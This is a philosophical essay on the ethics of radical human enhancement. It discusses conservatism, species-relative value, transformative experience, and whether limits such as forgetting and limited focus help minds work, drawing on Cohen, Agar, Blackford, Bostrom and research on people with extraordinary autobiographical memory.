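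*Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* applies both bases to humanity. Humans have produced science, art and a good deal of welfare, which most people think outweigh the evil they have done. They also share a biological and cultural history. Chimpanzees share some of the biological history and dogs some of the cultural history, but only humans took part in developing the capacities that make us persons. Pugh and colleagues can therefore distinguish this loyalty from racism, which rests on no valuable relationship.

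Pugh and colleagues also draw on John Cottingham, who holds that a partiality is justified if it belongs in most plausible blueprints for human flourishing. He thinks most of us need some loyalty wider than those to ourselves and our friends. Pugh and colleagues add that a person's life has more meaning if she can see herself as part of a joint human enterprise. But they point out that Cottingham's test would also justify racial partiality if it happened to help people flourish. Cottingham himself was sceptical about partiality for a group as large as humanity, and so is Scheffler. Pugh and colleagues end their 2016 chapter by admitting that if their account fails, partiality for humanity may just be speciesism.

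I have a different doubt, about the step from human *beings* to human *traits*. Partiality to my brother gives me a reason to help him, which might mean curing his bad temper. It gives me no general reason to keep him as he is. Pugh and colleagues try to justify the step by saying that our traits have value for us as products of our shared history. Perhaps they do, as a family recipe does. But this value is much closer to Cohen's personal value than to the loyalty that makes me swim towards my brother, and it is presumably weaker than that loyalty.

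The same doubt arises about who the loyalty excludes. The woman's uploaded neighbour shared in human history for as long as she did, and his ancestors were part of it too. Posthumans descended from us could also claim that history, so a loyalty based on it is a poor reason to exclude them.

### How much can partiality justify?

McMahan, whom Pugh and colleagues quote, says that partiality for our species could at most justify doing "marginally more" for its members and couldn't lower what we owe to anyone else. So if protecting persons required changing human nature, partiality couldn't justify leaving it unchanged. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson argue that it does require this. Technology is making it possible for a small group to destroy the human race, and they think that preventing this may require moral enhancement, which strengthens attitudes such as altruism and empathy. For their argument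 to work, the treatment would have to reach the few people who would want to cause such a disaster, and they seem the least likely to take it.

Bioconservatives also have a reply, which *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* accepts. We don't harm anyone by not creating them, so when we decide what kinds of beings to create, there may be no person whose claim outweighs partiality. Even a weak reason could then justify refusing to replace humans with superior posthumans. The reply doesn't apply to an adult who already exists and wants the enhancement for herself.

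Partiality based on a shared history gives reason to object only to changes that make a real break in that history, and human beings have changed a great deal without such a break. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* uses All Souls College to distinguish "organic" changes, which respect what exists, from changes that don't. The college has installed plumbing and electricity and moved from quills to computers, and it is still the same college. It would not be the same if it turned the chapel into a gym or put a glass tower in the middle of the main quad. For humanity, a comparable change might be Robert Sparrow's example of ensuring that all new babies are girls. Pugh and colleagues think the conservative could reject this even if it led to a better outcome. They admit that many cases will be borderline and that they have no exact test for them.

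### Envy, a longer life and a new kind of mind

Envy is a borderline case only if one imagines abolishing it for everybody. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* describes a husband, Charles, whose pathological envy is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Anger management and psychotherapy haven't worked, so he takes a drug that reduces envy in order to conserve the marriage. Even if his envy has some personal value, his marriage has far more. Charlotte isn't disloyal if she wants him to change, because she wants the same husband without the envy, not a different one.

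Removing envy from all future children would change humanity itself. But humans seem to have become much less violent over their history, as Steven Pinker has argued, and hardly anyone mourns the violence. A conservative could answer that peaceful people still have the capacity for violence, whereas the genetic change would remove the capacity for envy. That difference is real, but Cohen said he would not want to lose *all* our bad features, and humans without envy would still have plenty. His argument supports some regret about the change, but unless envy turns out to be bound up with something better, that regret seems too weak a reason to make future people suffer from it.

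A longer life is harder for the conservative to oppose, because it preserves an existing person. Edward, with his thirty extra years, keeps the memory, hearing and strength that he would otherwise have lost. Pugh and colleagues compare this to replacing worn stonework on an old building. Nebel's principle also favours the longer life, since an existing person's life usually goes better for her if it continues. Pugh and colleagues add that for most of history people lived for substantially less than forty years, so there is little reason to treat a lifespan of seventy-two as sacred. But average lifespans were low largely because so many children died, and some people reached seventy in every age, so this argument is weaker than it sounds.

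The thousand years that the woman turned down would preserve her even better than thirty years would preserve Edward, but if everyone had them, people would either have far fewer children or run out of room. The old human pattern in which a child knows her grandparents and then outlives them would become rare. So conserving human beings can conflict with conserving the human way of life, and Cohen's view doesn't determine which should take priority. Pugh and colleagues think that it favours extending existing lives over creating new generations. I think they are right about the people who are already here, because preserving a general pattern seems a poor reason to let someone die who wants to live. It might be a reason for humanity to introduce the drugs slowly.

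Suppose the visitors offer to build our children's minds on a new plan. Memories would pass freely from one child to another. The children would have no moods and would not care more for one person than for another. The visitors assure us that such lives are better than ours, and we believe them. The conservative case is strongest here. We would wrong no one by declining to create these children, and they could take little part in the friendships, jokes and quarrels that we would otherwise hand on. Scheffler's point also applies, since we value those things and have reason to preserve them. If we could survive some catastrophe only by creating the new minds, this reason would probably be outweighed, but it seems good enough for refusing an ordinary improvement.

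The argument doesn't extend easily to a faithful upload, whose mind keeps its old plan. Cohen did imagine a man who gradually replaces his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene "ghastly". Pugh and colleagues share some of this reaction and suggest that a conservative has some reason to prefer enhancements without synthetic parts. But they don't explain what makes synthetic parts worse, so Cohen's example may only be unpleasant to imagine.

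The visitors could also offer the new minds in a thousand small steps, with each generation differing slightly from its parents. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* holds that even radical change can preserve a shared history if it is gradual enough, just as overlapping memories can keep someone the same person although in old age she remembers nothing of her childhood. On this account, partiality for humanity is mainly an objection to sudden change. But the earlier paper on Cohen pointed out that a glass tower would spoil All Souls however slowly it was built. The analogy doesn't remove this worry, because someone can remain the same person and still gradually lose what she most cared about. A conservative who thinks humanity could do the same must object to the result as well as the speed, and say which human traits matter to humanity as the chapel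 matters to the college.

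## By whose standards should a posthuman life be judged?

Anyone who tries to say which human traits matter most will use human standards, and a posthuman might rank the same traits differently. Some people infer that a posthuman life has value only if it benefits human beings. Others infer that human opinions about such a life are worthless, because only posthumans will know what it is like.

### From human judges to human interests

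Routley and Routley reconstruct an argument for the view that only human interests count. They think it lies behind much human chauvinism, although they had never seen anyone state all its premises:

1. Values depend on what valuers prefer.
2. What valuers prefer depends on their interests.
3. Valuers are human beings.
4. So values depend on human interests.

"Depend on" has to mean that nothing else makes a difference. If the conclusion were true, we could work out the worth of a posthuman life by adding up what humans would gain or lose from it. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

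The Routleys think the premise about preferences needs correcting, because people can prefer what they know to be less valuable, as when someone watches a bad film while a good one is on another channel. They replace preferences with judgements of value made by suitable valuers. They also doubt that all valuers are human, and posthumans who valued anything would prove them right. A defender of the argument can accept both corrections by replacing "humans" with "persons", and would then conclude that values depend on the interests of persons.

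The Routleys reject the premise about interests outright. They compare it to a familiar argument for egoism, that since people always act on their own preferences, they always act for their own advantage. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger acts on her own preference but not for her own advantage. Groups can be unselfish too. The Routleys' example is an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never expects to see. A defender of the premise might say that the environmentalist has an interest in knowing that the wilderness exists. But the premise is false if "interests" means advantages, and if it includes whatever anyone cares about, the conclusion is only that values depend on what valuers value, which gives humans no privilege.

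The Routleys call this the Group Selfishness argument, and its failure shows that judging from a human standpoint is different from caring only about humans. Williams and Hayward were probably right that we can't avoid the human standpoint, but a person using human standards can still judge that two posthumans have a splendid friendship, even if no human benefits from it. Conversely, someone who believed that values were written into the universe might still believe that those values favoured only humans.

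The Routleys argue that something can be valuable for its own sake even if its value depends on how valuers would rank it. Those valuers can be ideal ones who don't exist, so the ranking need not match the preferences of actual humans. This is their answer to defenders of human chauvinism, who sometimes say that the only alternative is to believe in mysterious values that have nothing to do with any valuer. Anyone who says that everything else is valuable only because it serves human interests must also treat those interests as valuable for their own sake, or else keep naming further goals that they serve. Once he admits that one thing is valuable for its own sake, he can't object on grounds of logic when someone adds a posthuman life.

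So humans could value a posthuman life for its own sake. Nicholas Agar objects that if they understood what radical enhancement involved, they would often find that life worse than their own.

### Agar's two scales

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar defends species-relativism, the view that experiences properly valued by members of one species may lack value for members of another. He allows that some things, such as pain, may matter across species. He also denies that moral truth varies between cultures, and thinks species boundaries are more likely to be morally significant than cultural ones.

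Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, questions Bostrom's expectation that posthumans would go on enjoying chess and quantum physics by pointing out that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. This is a good reason to doubt that posthumans would share our pleasures, but a weaker reason to think their lives would be inferior. A chimpanzee that judged human life by its own standards would notice that we rarely pick lice and overlook the value of our music.

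*The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post about Agar's book, sets out his reasoning. Agar argues that humans should promote their own values, and that radical enhancement may create beings who are not human and whose experiences therefore lack value for humans. He concludes that humans should not pursue it. The post raises a question in response: if posthuman experiences lack value only from our perspective, why not switch to a perspective from which they have value?

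In *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, Davies connects Agar with evaluative conservatism, which could answer the question of whose standards to use. Like Cohen's conservatism, it gives some preference to the values in our present way of life, but it doesn't settle how much.

Agar also relies on a precautionary principle, which holds that a chance of a very bad outcome can justify avoiding an activity. *The Species-Relativist Argument* cites Neil Manson's point that this is only a template. Anyone using it must specify how bad the outcome must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution should follow. Those details matter here because the possibility that "posthumans may not enjoy what we enjoy" is much less alarming than the disasters people usually invoke the principle to avoid.

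In his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar asks whether an enhancement would be good for the person who has it. *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014), from the same blog, explains Agar's two ways of measuring this. On the objective ideal, the more an enhancement increases a capacity, the better it is for the person. The gains may shrink, as when a second four hundred years of life adds less than the first, but they never become losses. On the anthropocentric ideal, which uses human standards, gains sometimes do become losses. For example, another 100 IQ points might make someone's life better, but another 500 might make it worse.

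Agar explains the reversal with a distinction he takes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Prize money is an external good of chess, because it comes from winning but could also come from other things. Planning an attack and thinking through an endgame are internal goods, which a person gets only by playing. An enhancement can increase the external goods and destroy the internal ones.

Suppose the woman of forty plays at a chess club every Thursday, and a surgeon offers her a brain chip with the powers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue could evaluate 200 million positions per second and, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, held 700,000 games in its memory. On the objective scale, the chip improves her enormously. She makes fewer mistakes, beats everyone without a chip, and wins a lot of money until her rivals buy chips too.

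She may do worse on the human scale. She used to spend ten minutes suspecting that her bishop was on the wrong square before she saw why. Now she sees the best move as soon as she looks at the board. She no longer plans, she has nothing left to learn, and she can't enjoy going over the game with an opponent who had half seen the same idea. If those were her reasons for playing, chess is now worse for her, even though the chip has made her a better player.

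Agar thinks we lose interest in feats like these because we can't accurately imagine performing them. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (2014), the next post in the series, describes his chess example. Fans can follow Kasparov's notes on his games because he was once about as good as they are, but nobody can imagine evaluating 200 million positions in a second. The post objects that this explains what excites us but doesn't show what is valuable. Watching is also different from playing, so the woman's games might be the best part of her week even if they bore everyone else in the club.

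The loss also depends on how the chip works. If it only gives her moves, she might as well read them off a screen. If it let her consciously explore all those positions and delight in them, she would have internal goods that no human has ever had. Agar accepts that superhumans might find their new capacities thrilling, much as adults come to appreciate things that mean nothing to children. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that players with chips would still have room for ingenuity, unless the chips contained every possible game. So the example shows that she could lose some human goods while her measured ability rises, but not that her life as a whole would be worse.

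Agar's other sporting example is weaker. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas imagined respirocytes, robots a thousandth of a millimetre wide that would replace haemoglobin and let people sprint for fifteen minutes or more. Runners might then need a course of 262 miles instead of 26.2. Agar expects us to find this less interesting than Haile Gebrselassie's 2008 Berlin marathon, which he ran in 2:03:59. But *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* points out that anyone who can imagine running fast and running for a long time can presumably imagine doing both. The respirocytes would change the distance much more than the activity. Whether an enhancement destroys an internal good therefore depends on what it does to the activity, not simply on how far it exceeds the human range.

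### How human are human standards?

Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, agrees with Agar that no values have authority over us independently of what we care about. But he doubts that humans share enough values to support Agar's conclusions. People everywhere have cared about the survival of their societies, some parts of their own flourishing, their children and other kin, and to some extent strangers. Beyond that they disagree, and Blackford thinks some of the disagreements are permanent. Many people, for example, have no interest in chess. Even at the woman's club, some members may play only to win, and they would readily have the chip fitted.

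Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to whatever values he shares with his readers. This would make his case more believable, but he could no longer tell a reader who wants the chip that she has misunderstood what is good for human beings.

Even if more values are universal than Blackford thinks, they may not favour staying as we are. They might include rich experience and the power to act on the world, which could be reasons for radical enhancement. They might also include a dislike of our own limits. In an exchange with Samuel Scheffler about mortality, the philosopher Niko Kolodny asked why we shouldn't "chafe at being confined to the merely human", and Blackford thinks such chafing may be part of human nature. Human standards can therefore give a person reasons to stop being human.

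Agar anticipates some of this. He grants that people want longer lives and greater powers, but he fears that radical enhancement would satisfy those wishes at the expense of other things they value. That worry is sensible, and the chess example illustrates it, but it concerns a conflict between human values, which people settle differently. The woman may forgo prize money to keep her Thursdays, while another player may decide that finding out what perfect chess is like matters more to her.

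Blackford also challenges Agar's use of the biological idea of a species. Agar defines species by interbreeding, as biologists usually do, and he thinks radical enhancement will probably create reproductive barriers. Blackford replies that the barriers Agar describes are mostly psychological, and may be no greater than those that already exist between people of different cultures or classes. For example, ageless people might tend to marry each other, as rich people in Hollywood do.

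More importantly, Agar's main worries don't depend on these barriers. He fears, for example, that people with very long lives would become terrified of death and lose their attachments, which could happen even if they still had children with unenhanced people. Likewise, the chip could spoil the woman's chess without affecting whom she can have children with. Bronstein suggests rescuing species-relative value by defining a species as a group engaged in a common act of social reproduction. This fits Agar's concerns better, because people pass on a way of life through teaching and imitation as well as birth. But enhanced people could take part in social reproduction too, so many of them might remain human on this definition.

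The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues, and Blackford agrees, that our standard of goodness must be at least partly independent of our idea of human nature, because we already judge that human nature contains both good and bad. LeRoy Walters and Julie Gage Palmer, who wrote on the ethics of gene therapy in 1997, needed no posthuman perspective to be dissatisfied with human violence and want to moderate it. Buchanan concludes that there is nothing wrong with changing the bad parts of our nature if we can do so without endangering the good ones.

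Buchanan doesn't say where this standard comes from. Blackford suggests that humans may naturally develop standards by which they judge themselves inadequate. If so, Buchanan's point is compatible with using human standards, and rules out only treating "this is human" as if it meant "this is good". His condition about the good parts is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because someone who wants to remove envy has to know what else she would lose with it and rely on her present judgement of which parts are good.

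### When the choice changes the chooser

The change itself may alter that judgement. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it, such as what it is like for her to be a parent, and also changes something fundamental about her, such as her core values. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had. They couldn't have had that preference before the birth, because they had no particular child to prefer.

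Kauppinen is cautiously optimistic about the problem of not knowing what an experience will be like. Achievement, friendship and meaning are not merely feelings, so a person can sometimes choose rationally for their sake without knowing how her life will feel. If the woman learns that a treatment would end all her friendships, she doesn't need to know how their absence would feel before she refuses. But this helps her less if the treatment would also stop her valuing friendship, because she would then have to decide whether her present opinion of friendship should settle the matter.

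Bykvist describes the same difficulty in an ordinary case. Should a career-driven person who is thinking about having a child consult the person she is now, or the family-oriented person she expects to become? Imagine that the woman gives marks out of ten to her present life and to a radically enhanced one:

| | Her present life | The enhanced life |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she has now | 7 | 4 |
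| By the values she would have afterwards | 3 | 9 |

She should refuse by her present values and accept by her later ones. The fact that 9 is more than 7 doesn't settle the choice, because the marks come from different markers, and a generous marker's 9 may be worth less than a strict marker's 7. She also can't settle it by waiting to see which choice she will be glad of. If she accepts, she will be glad that she did, and if she refuses, she will probably be glad that the later values will never exist.

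Agar warns against judging a transformation by the values people hold after it. His favourite example is the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over sleeping humans, who wake up with their memories intact but with the aliens' values. They can no longer love or feel ambition, but they cooperate well, feel much better and urge everyone else to join them. Their contentment is poor evidence that they are better off, because the takeover would have made them content whether or not their new life was good.

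The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies to Agar with examples of people who trusted their present values too much. Romans feared that Christians would welcome the barbarians, and white segregationists in the American South thought racial integration would destroy everything they cared about. He wonders whether Agar is in a similar position. Blackford likewise points out that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos.

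These examples are a good reason for modesty, but we approve of those changes partly because we are their products, and the victims of the Body Snatchers could say the same. The segregationist differs from the victims, who were changed in their sleep, because he could have found out while he was still a segregationist that his beliefs about black people were false. So a change of values deserves more trust if a person could reach it by learning and thinking than if a treatment installs it. This test is least useful for the most radical enhancements, since an enhanced person might have excellent reasons that nobody else can follow.

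Blackford thinks we may have to act on our present values, but that this needn't stop them from changing, because most of us already value some openness to change. Children want to grow up, even though they dimly sense that adults care about different things. Someone who trains as a doctor expects her priorities to change and may want them to. Agnes Callard calls this kind of change aspiration, and contrasts it with adventures such as a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself".

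Blackford classes radical enhancement as a risky adventure because nobody has yet undergone it, whereas a medical student can watch doctors at work. Later volunteers could look to earlier ones as examples, but the people best able to describe the enhanced life would be those whose values it had already changed.

Changing gradually would reduce some of these risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love as a gradual transformation. Smiling at someone or having coffee or dinner with them isn't transformative, but after several decades together, a person may see that she could never have imagined such a bond. Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancements, with pauses to review the changes and decide whether to continue.

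Changing in steps, with pauses to take stock, gives people more information and a chance to stop, but it doesn't tell them whose values to use. At each pause, a person would judge the next step with values that the last step had altered. After twenty steps that each looked like an improvement, they could be living a life that would have horrified them at the start. That wouldn't prove they had gone wrong, since decades of marriage or medicine can also take people where they never meant to go. But this possibility is a reason to keep early steps reversible and to listen to people who haven't taken them.

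### Is there a right answer?

Suppose the woman accepts a series of cognitive enhancements. Ten years later she says her life has never been better, and that she can't remember what she saw in chess or in most of her old friends. Her brother, who has had no enhancements, thinks she is worse off. Whether either of them is mistaken depends on what makes a judgement of value true.

If there are objective truths about what makes a life good, neither her satisfaction nor his humanity settles the matter. Such truths would not by themselves favour enhancement, since it may be objectively true that friendship is worth more than cleverness. Agar's "objective ideal" is misleading here because it only measures how much a capacity has grown. As Blackford points out, someone who thinks that values depend on the species should argue against values that hold for everyone, not against measurements.

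Some people think an objective standard demands enhancement. In a 2014 manifesto that Blackford discusses, Ted Chu holds that humanity should create artificial "cosmic beings" to carry evolution forward, and that human happiness matters only so far as it serves this purpose. Blackford asks why anyone should adopt a goal that serves nothing they care about, and doubts that the idea of a standard with such authority is even coherent. The Routleys' regress also applies to Chu. He asks what a happy humanity is *for*, but if that question is fair, we can also ask what the cosmic beings are for. If he answers that they are valuable for their own sake, he needs to explain why happy humans are not.

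Someone who believes in objective values has a further reason to listen to the woman if her enhancements have made her better at recognising those values. But there would need to be evidence that they have, since being much better at mathematics doesn't make someone a better judge of friendship.

If values are relative to species, the woman and her brother can both be right, provided that she is no longer human. Her experiences have value for her kind and not for his. He would have had a good reason to refuse the enhancements himself, and she may have had one too while she was still human. But he would have no reason to pity her now. (Whether she would matter more than he does is a different question, although Agar fears that radically enhanced people might have a higher moral status.)

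The biological definition makes the standards for judging her life depend on whom she can have children with, which seems odd. If she can still have children with ordinary humans after the enhancements, she is still human, so human standards apply to her and she may be wrong about her own life. If she can have children only with other enhanced people, the same life might be good for her. A species-relativist does better to base the standards on a shared form of life, but then he has to decide how much of it she can give up before human standards no longer apply.

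If values are relative to each valuer, the valuer's species is irrelevant. She can be right by her own standards and her brother by his, and she would also have been right to refuse ten years earlier if her values at the time favoured refusing. This is close to Blackford's own view, and it fits the variety of things people want from their lives. But on this view, we could say that we would hate to join the victims of the Body Snatchers, but we could not say that they had lost anything by their new standards. It also gives a society whose members disagree no way to decide what to permit. Blackford thinks public argument has to appeal to values that people hope they share. He assumes that everyone wants to keep the bonds that depend on our feeling for one another, and says that enhancement should at least not undermine them.

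The Routleys' ideal valuers suggest a position between these views, that the better life is the one a suitable judge would rank higher, whether or not such a judge exists. It seems reasonable to require that the judge can appreciate both lives. The brother can't, because he doesn't know what the enhanced life is like, and the woman can't either if she no longer understands why anyone would spend an evening playing chess with a friend. She would be a much better judge if the enhancement left her able to enjoy those evenings, even if she now liked something else more.

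## Do any human limitations make minds work better?

People who disagree about what makes a life good can still agree that a limitation is useful. If forgetting helped people to reason, for example, the woman of forty and a posthuman who cared only about mathematics would both have a reason to go on forgetting. Such a limitation has an instrumental advantage, meaning that it helps to produce something good. Whether some limitations are themselves part of a good is a separate question. To find out which limitations are useful, we have to look at why humans have them and what happens to people who are less limited in these ways.

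### Why haven't we evolved to be better already?

Many people suspect that tinkering with a healthy brain will damage it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, think there is some truth in this. Even repairing the body is hard, and some claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900. Improving a brain that already works, and that nobody understands well, should be harder still. They turn the suspicion into a question about any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the limitation may have an unnoticed benefit. They describe three kinds of answer that would remove this reason for suspicion.

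One reason a human limitation may no longer be useful is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, and in newborn babies it accounts for about 60% of metabolism. Our ancestors were often short of food, so a brain that used more energy could have killed them. A bigger head also made birth more dangerous, because walking upright keeps the human birth canal narrow. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have relaxed both constraints. A treatment that slightly prolonged brain growth in infancy would therefore pass the test, since we can see why it would have been dangerous for our ancestors and why it would be less dangerous for us.

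Sleep saves energy too, but it also has other functions, which scientists don't fully understand and cheap food can't replace. So Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about drugs like modafinil, which keeps people awake.

Another answer is that we want something different from what evolution favours. An easy way to switch off fertility would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants, but people who use contraception are glad to have it. Bostrom and Sandberg make the same argument about several painful emotions, including envy of other people's status, which may have helped our ancestors compete while making them miserable.

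The treatment for envy that the woman turned down therefore passes if she can say what people without envy would do worse and decides that she doesn't mind. She may well accept people competing less for status, but she might object if they were also slower to notice unfairness.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't have produced the improvement, or hasn't had time to. No animal could grow a silicon chip, so we can't tell from the lack of chips in our heads whether they would be useful there. Useful mutations can also spread very slowly. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, one that raised reproductive success by 0.1% would need about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. That is some 230,000 years, about as long as our species has existed.

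For some enhancements, it isn't obvious why evolution hasn't already produced them. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) imagine a pill that improves long-term memory. A good memory seems useful for survival, so if a simple chemical change could improve it, we should wonder what the change would make worse. They mention the "Doogie" mice, which geneticists engineered to have better memories, but which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

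### How good are evolution's designs?

The heuristic can seem to assume that evolution usually gets things right. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected in 2011 that it relies on a false assumption of this sort, and Bostrom and colleagues reply to them. Plenty of evidence supports Powell and Buchanan's side, much of it from Bostrom and Sandberg's own examples.

Natural selection can't plan ahead, so we should expect it to produce certain kinds of bad design. The appendix, for example, does little for us and can become fatally infected, but a smaller appendix is even more prone to infection, so selection can't shrink it away in small steps. Similarly, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, but two copies cause a potentially fatal anaemia. If both parents have one copy, each of their children has a 25% chance of inheriting two. Where malaria is common, everyone would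 be better off with exactly one copy, but ordinary inheritance can't bring that about. Curing the anaemia while keeping the protection would not destroy any hidden benefit.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that their heuristic is a way to look for exactly these failures. They add that overestimating evolution only makes the test too strict, so an enhancement that still passes is more likely to be safe. This is a good reply for someone deciding whether an enhancement is safe, but a test that is too strict will also put people off treatments that would have helped them.

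The argument that forgetting must be useful because evolution left us with it relies on the assumption that Powell and Buchanan reject. The heuristic gives someone who wants to defend a limitation a reason to look for a benefit, but she still has to find one.

### Too much focus

Attention is a good case to examine because we can work out why more of it isn't always better. Suppose a man is picking blackberries and the next bush is five minutes' walk away. He picks the easy berries first, so after *t* minutes he has picked a fraction 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) of the bush's berries. How long should he stay?

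| Minutes at each bush | Share of the bush picked | Bushes' worth of berries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 4.5 |
| 2.9 | 82% | 6.3 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 4.0 |

He does best if he leaves after about 2.9 minutes. In general, if *F*(*t*) is the amount he has picked from a bush after *t* minutes and *T* is the walking time, he should leave when *F*′(*t*) = *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). At that moment, he is picking berries at the same rate as his overall average, including the time he spends walking. A drug that kept him at each bush for ten minutes would make him more thorough, but he would gather over a third fewer berries.

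People can err in either direction on many mental tasks, such as deciding when to give up on one approach to a problem and try another. More focus should therefore help people who give up too soon and hinder people who already persist for about the right time. Some drug trials fit this pattern. Randall, Shneerson and File found in 2005 that modafinil improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. Farah and colleagues reported in 2009 that amphetamine helped low scorers on a test of finding remote links between words but made high scorers do worse.

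Results like these call for caution because when researchers sort people by one imperfect test, the low scorers tend to do better next time and the high scorers worse, even without a drug. The trials also don't show that ordinary people have the best amount of focus. Our ancestors had to notice predators at the edge of their vision but didn't have to read for hours, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may now be too easily distracted for office work.

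Improving one ability can also make another worse. Working memory is the capacity to hold things in mind while using them. People with a lot of it do better on many tests, but in experiments they often fail to hear their own name in a conversation they are ignoring. Shutting out other conversations helps someone listen to a friend at a party, but it could also make her miss a warning about a fire.

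If two abilities compete for a fixed resource and the present balance is the best one, a small shift towards either ability does little overall harm, because the gain nearly makes up for the loss. A large shift does much more harm, because each further gain is smaller and each further loss is bigger. This supports Agar's preference for moderate over radical enhancement, but only as long as the resource stays fixed. A radical enhancement that doubled the resource could improve both abilities at once.

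### People who remember nearly every day

The best-known argument for a mental limitation is that we need to forget details to think in general terms. In 1968 the Russian psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii complained that he was bad at remembering faces, because people's expressions kept changing and each one looked different to him. Perhaps he couldn't ignore the details that didn't matter. But he was only one man, and he may have been bad at faces for some other reason.

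In 2006 researchers in California described a woman, known as AJ, who could recall almost every day of her life from childhood. She called her memory "non-stop, uncontrollable and totally exhausting". Researchers have since identified nearly a hundred people with what they call highly superior autobiographical memory. Given a date from years ago, these people can usually say what day of the week it was and what they did. In *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, Talbot, Convertino and colleagues (2024) reviewed the 20 studies that met their criteria, eight of which examined a single person.

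On the whole, these people don't think badly, which suggests that people don't have to forget their past in order to think well. Their intelligence is generally normal, and in one study, 14 of them did no worse than a comparison group on tests of creative thinking. They are also better than other people at learning which name goes with which face, and one man was excellent at recognising celebrities, whereas Shereshevskii complained of trouble with faces. However, AJ had trouble switching between rules, and a group of 20 was less tolerant of ambiguity than a comparison group.

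Talbot and colleagues warn that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none, and a study of 14 people could easily miss a modest loss of creativity. These people also forget a great deal, which is a more serious difficulty. In one study, 30 of them remembered much more than others about dates a month, a year or ten years earlier, but no more about a date one week earlier. In another, participants swapped stories with the experimenter. They were later very good at recalling what they had said about their own lives, but no better than anyone else at recalling the experimenter's stories. They therefore show that people can remember far more of their own past without obvious harm to their thinking, but not what would happen to someone who remembered everything.

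Their memories may have a different drawback. The same group of 30 averaged 31.75 on a questionnaire about obsessive symptoms, close to the 33.3 typical of people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. But two men studied closely had no such symptoms, so an extraordinary memory doesn't require them. In a group of eight, those with stronger obsessive traits didn't recall their lives any faster or in more detail, though eight people are too few to settle the matter. Obsessiveness might also help produce the memories rather than result from them.

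These people also remember things that never happened. Patihis, Frenda and colleagues tested 20 of them in *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals* (2013). In one task, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and often remember a related word that wasn't there, such as "sleep". The people with extraordinary memories made this mistake too. In another task, participants saw a series of photographs and then received misleading information about it. The people with extraordinary memories had more false memories overall in this task than the comparison group.

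Patihis told National Geographic that the small sample mattered little because the results were straightforward, and that it would have been more of a problem if one group had shown no false memories. That is a fair defense of the claim that these people aren't immune, but it gives weaker support to the claim that they are at least as prone to error as everyone else. Talbot and colleagues also report a study of 15 people with this kind of memory who were more willing than others to say they had seen something before, which might explain part of the difference.

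The mistake with the word list is probably a side effect of something useful, since people who wrongly remember "sleep" have understood what the words have in common. If so, the people in these studies store an unusual amount of detail and still generalise like everyone else, with the same mistakes. This counts against the idea that we must lose details to see patterns.

### What could an upload leave behind?

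The woman's neighbour is an upload with no skull, and he runs on electricity instead of food, so he gets none of the benefits that small heads and economical brains may have given our ancestors. The same is true of some causes of ageing. One variant of the gene for apolipoprotein E makes diarrhoea less common in childhood but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease later in life. An upload has nothing to gain from either side of this trade-off. Limits on energy, head size and lifespan are biological in the sense that, if they ever helped us, it was because of the bodies we had.

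But his brain evolved under those limits, so a faithful copy of it would be just as forgetful and easily distracted until someone altered it. That person would then have to find out what else in his mind had come to depend on forgetting.

Other limitations would affect any finite mind. The blackberry calculation applies to anyone, with or without neurons, who has limited time, gets less and less from each task and loses time by switching. If the neighbour could pick ten times as fast but still needed five minutes to reach the next bush, he should leave after about 35 seconds, with 97% of the berries. He would leave fewer berries behind, but he would still have to choose when to move on. He could send out copies of himself to search while he concentrated on one bush, but then he would have to decide how many copies were worth running.

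Any mind that learns from limited experience also has to treat some different things as alike. To recognise a friend in both sunlight and lamplight, for example, a person has to ignore differences in how her face looks. But ignoring a detail doesn't require forgetting it. A mind with plenty of storage could keep both images and still know that they show the same person. Human forgetting may be one way of being selective that takes few resources, and a mind with better ways could do without it.

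This distinction between biological limits and the limits of any finite mind is only a rough guide, because all the evidence comes from human beings. The drugs changed how people used the brains they already had, and the people with extraordinary memories are ordinary in most other respects. The evolutionary heuristic is also less useful for radically different minds. Natural selection never acted on minds made of silicon, so the fact that ours aren't silicon is not evidence that such minds have a hidden drawback, or that they are safe. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that radical departures from nature raise separate problems about fitting new parts to old ones.

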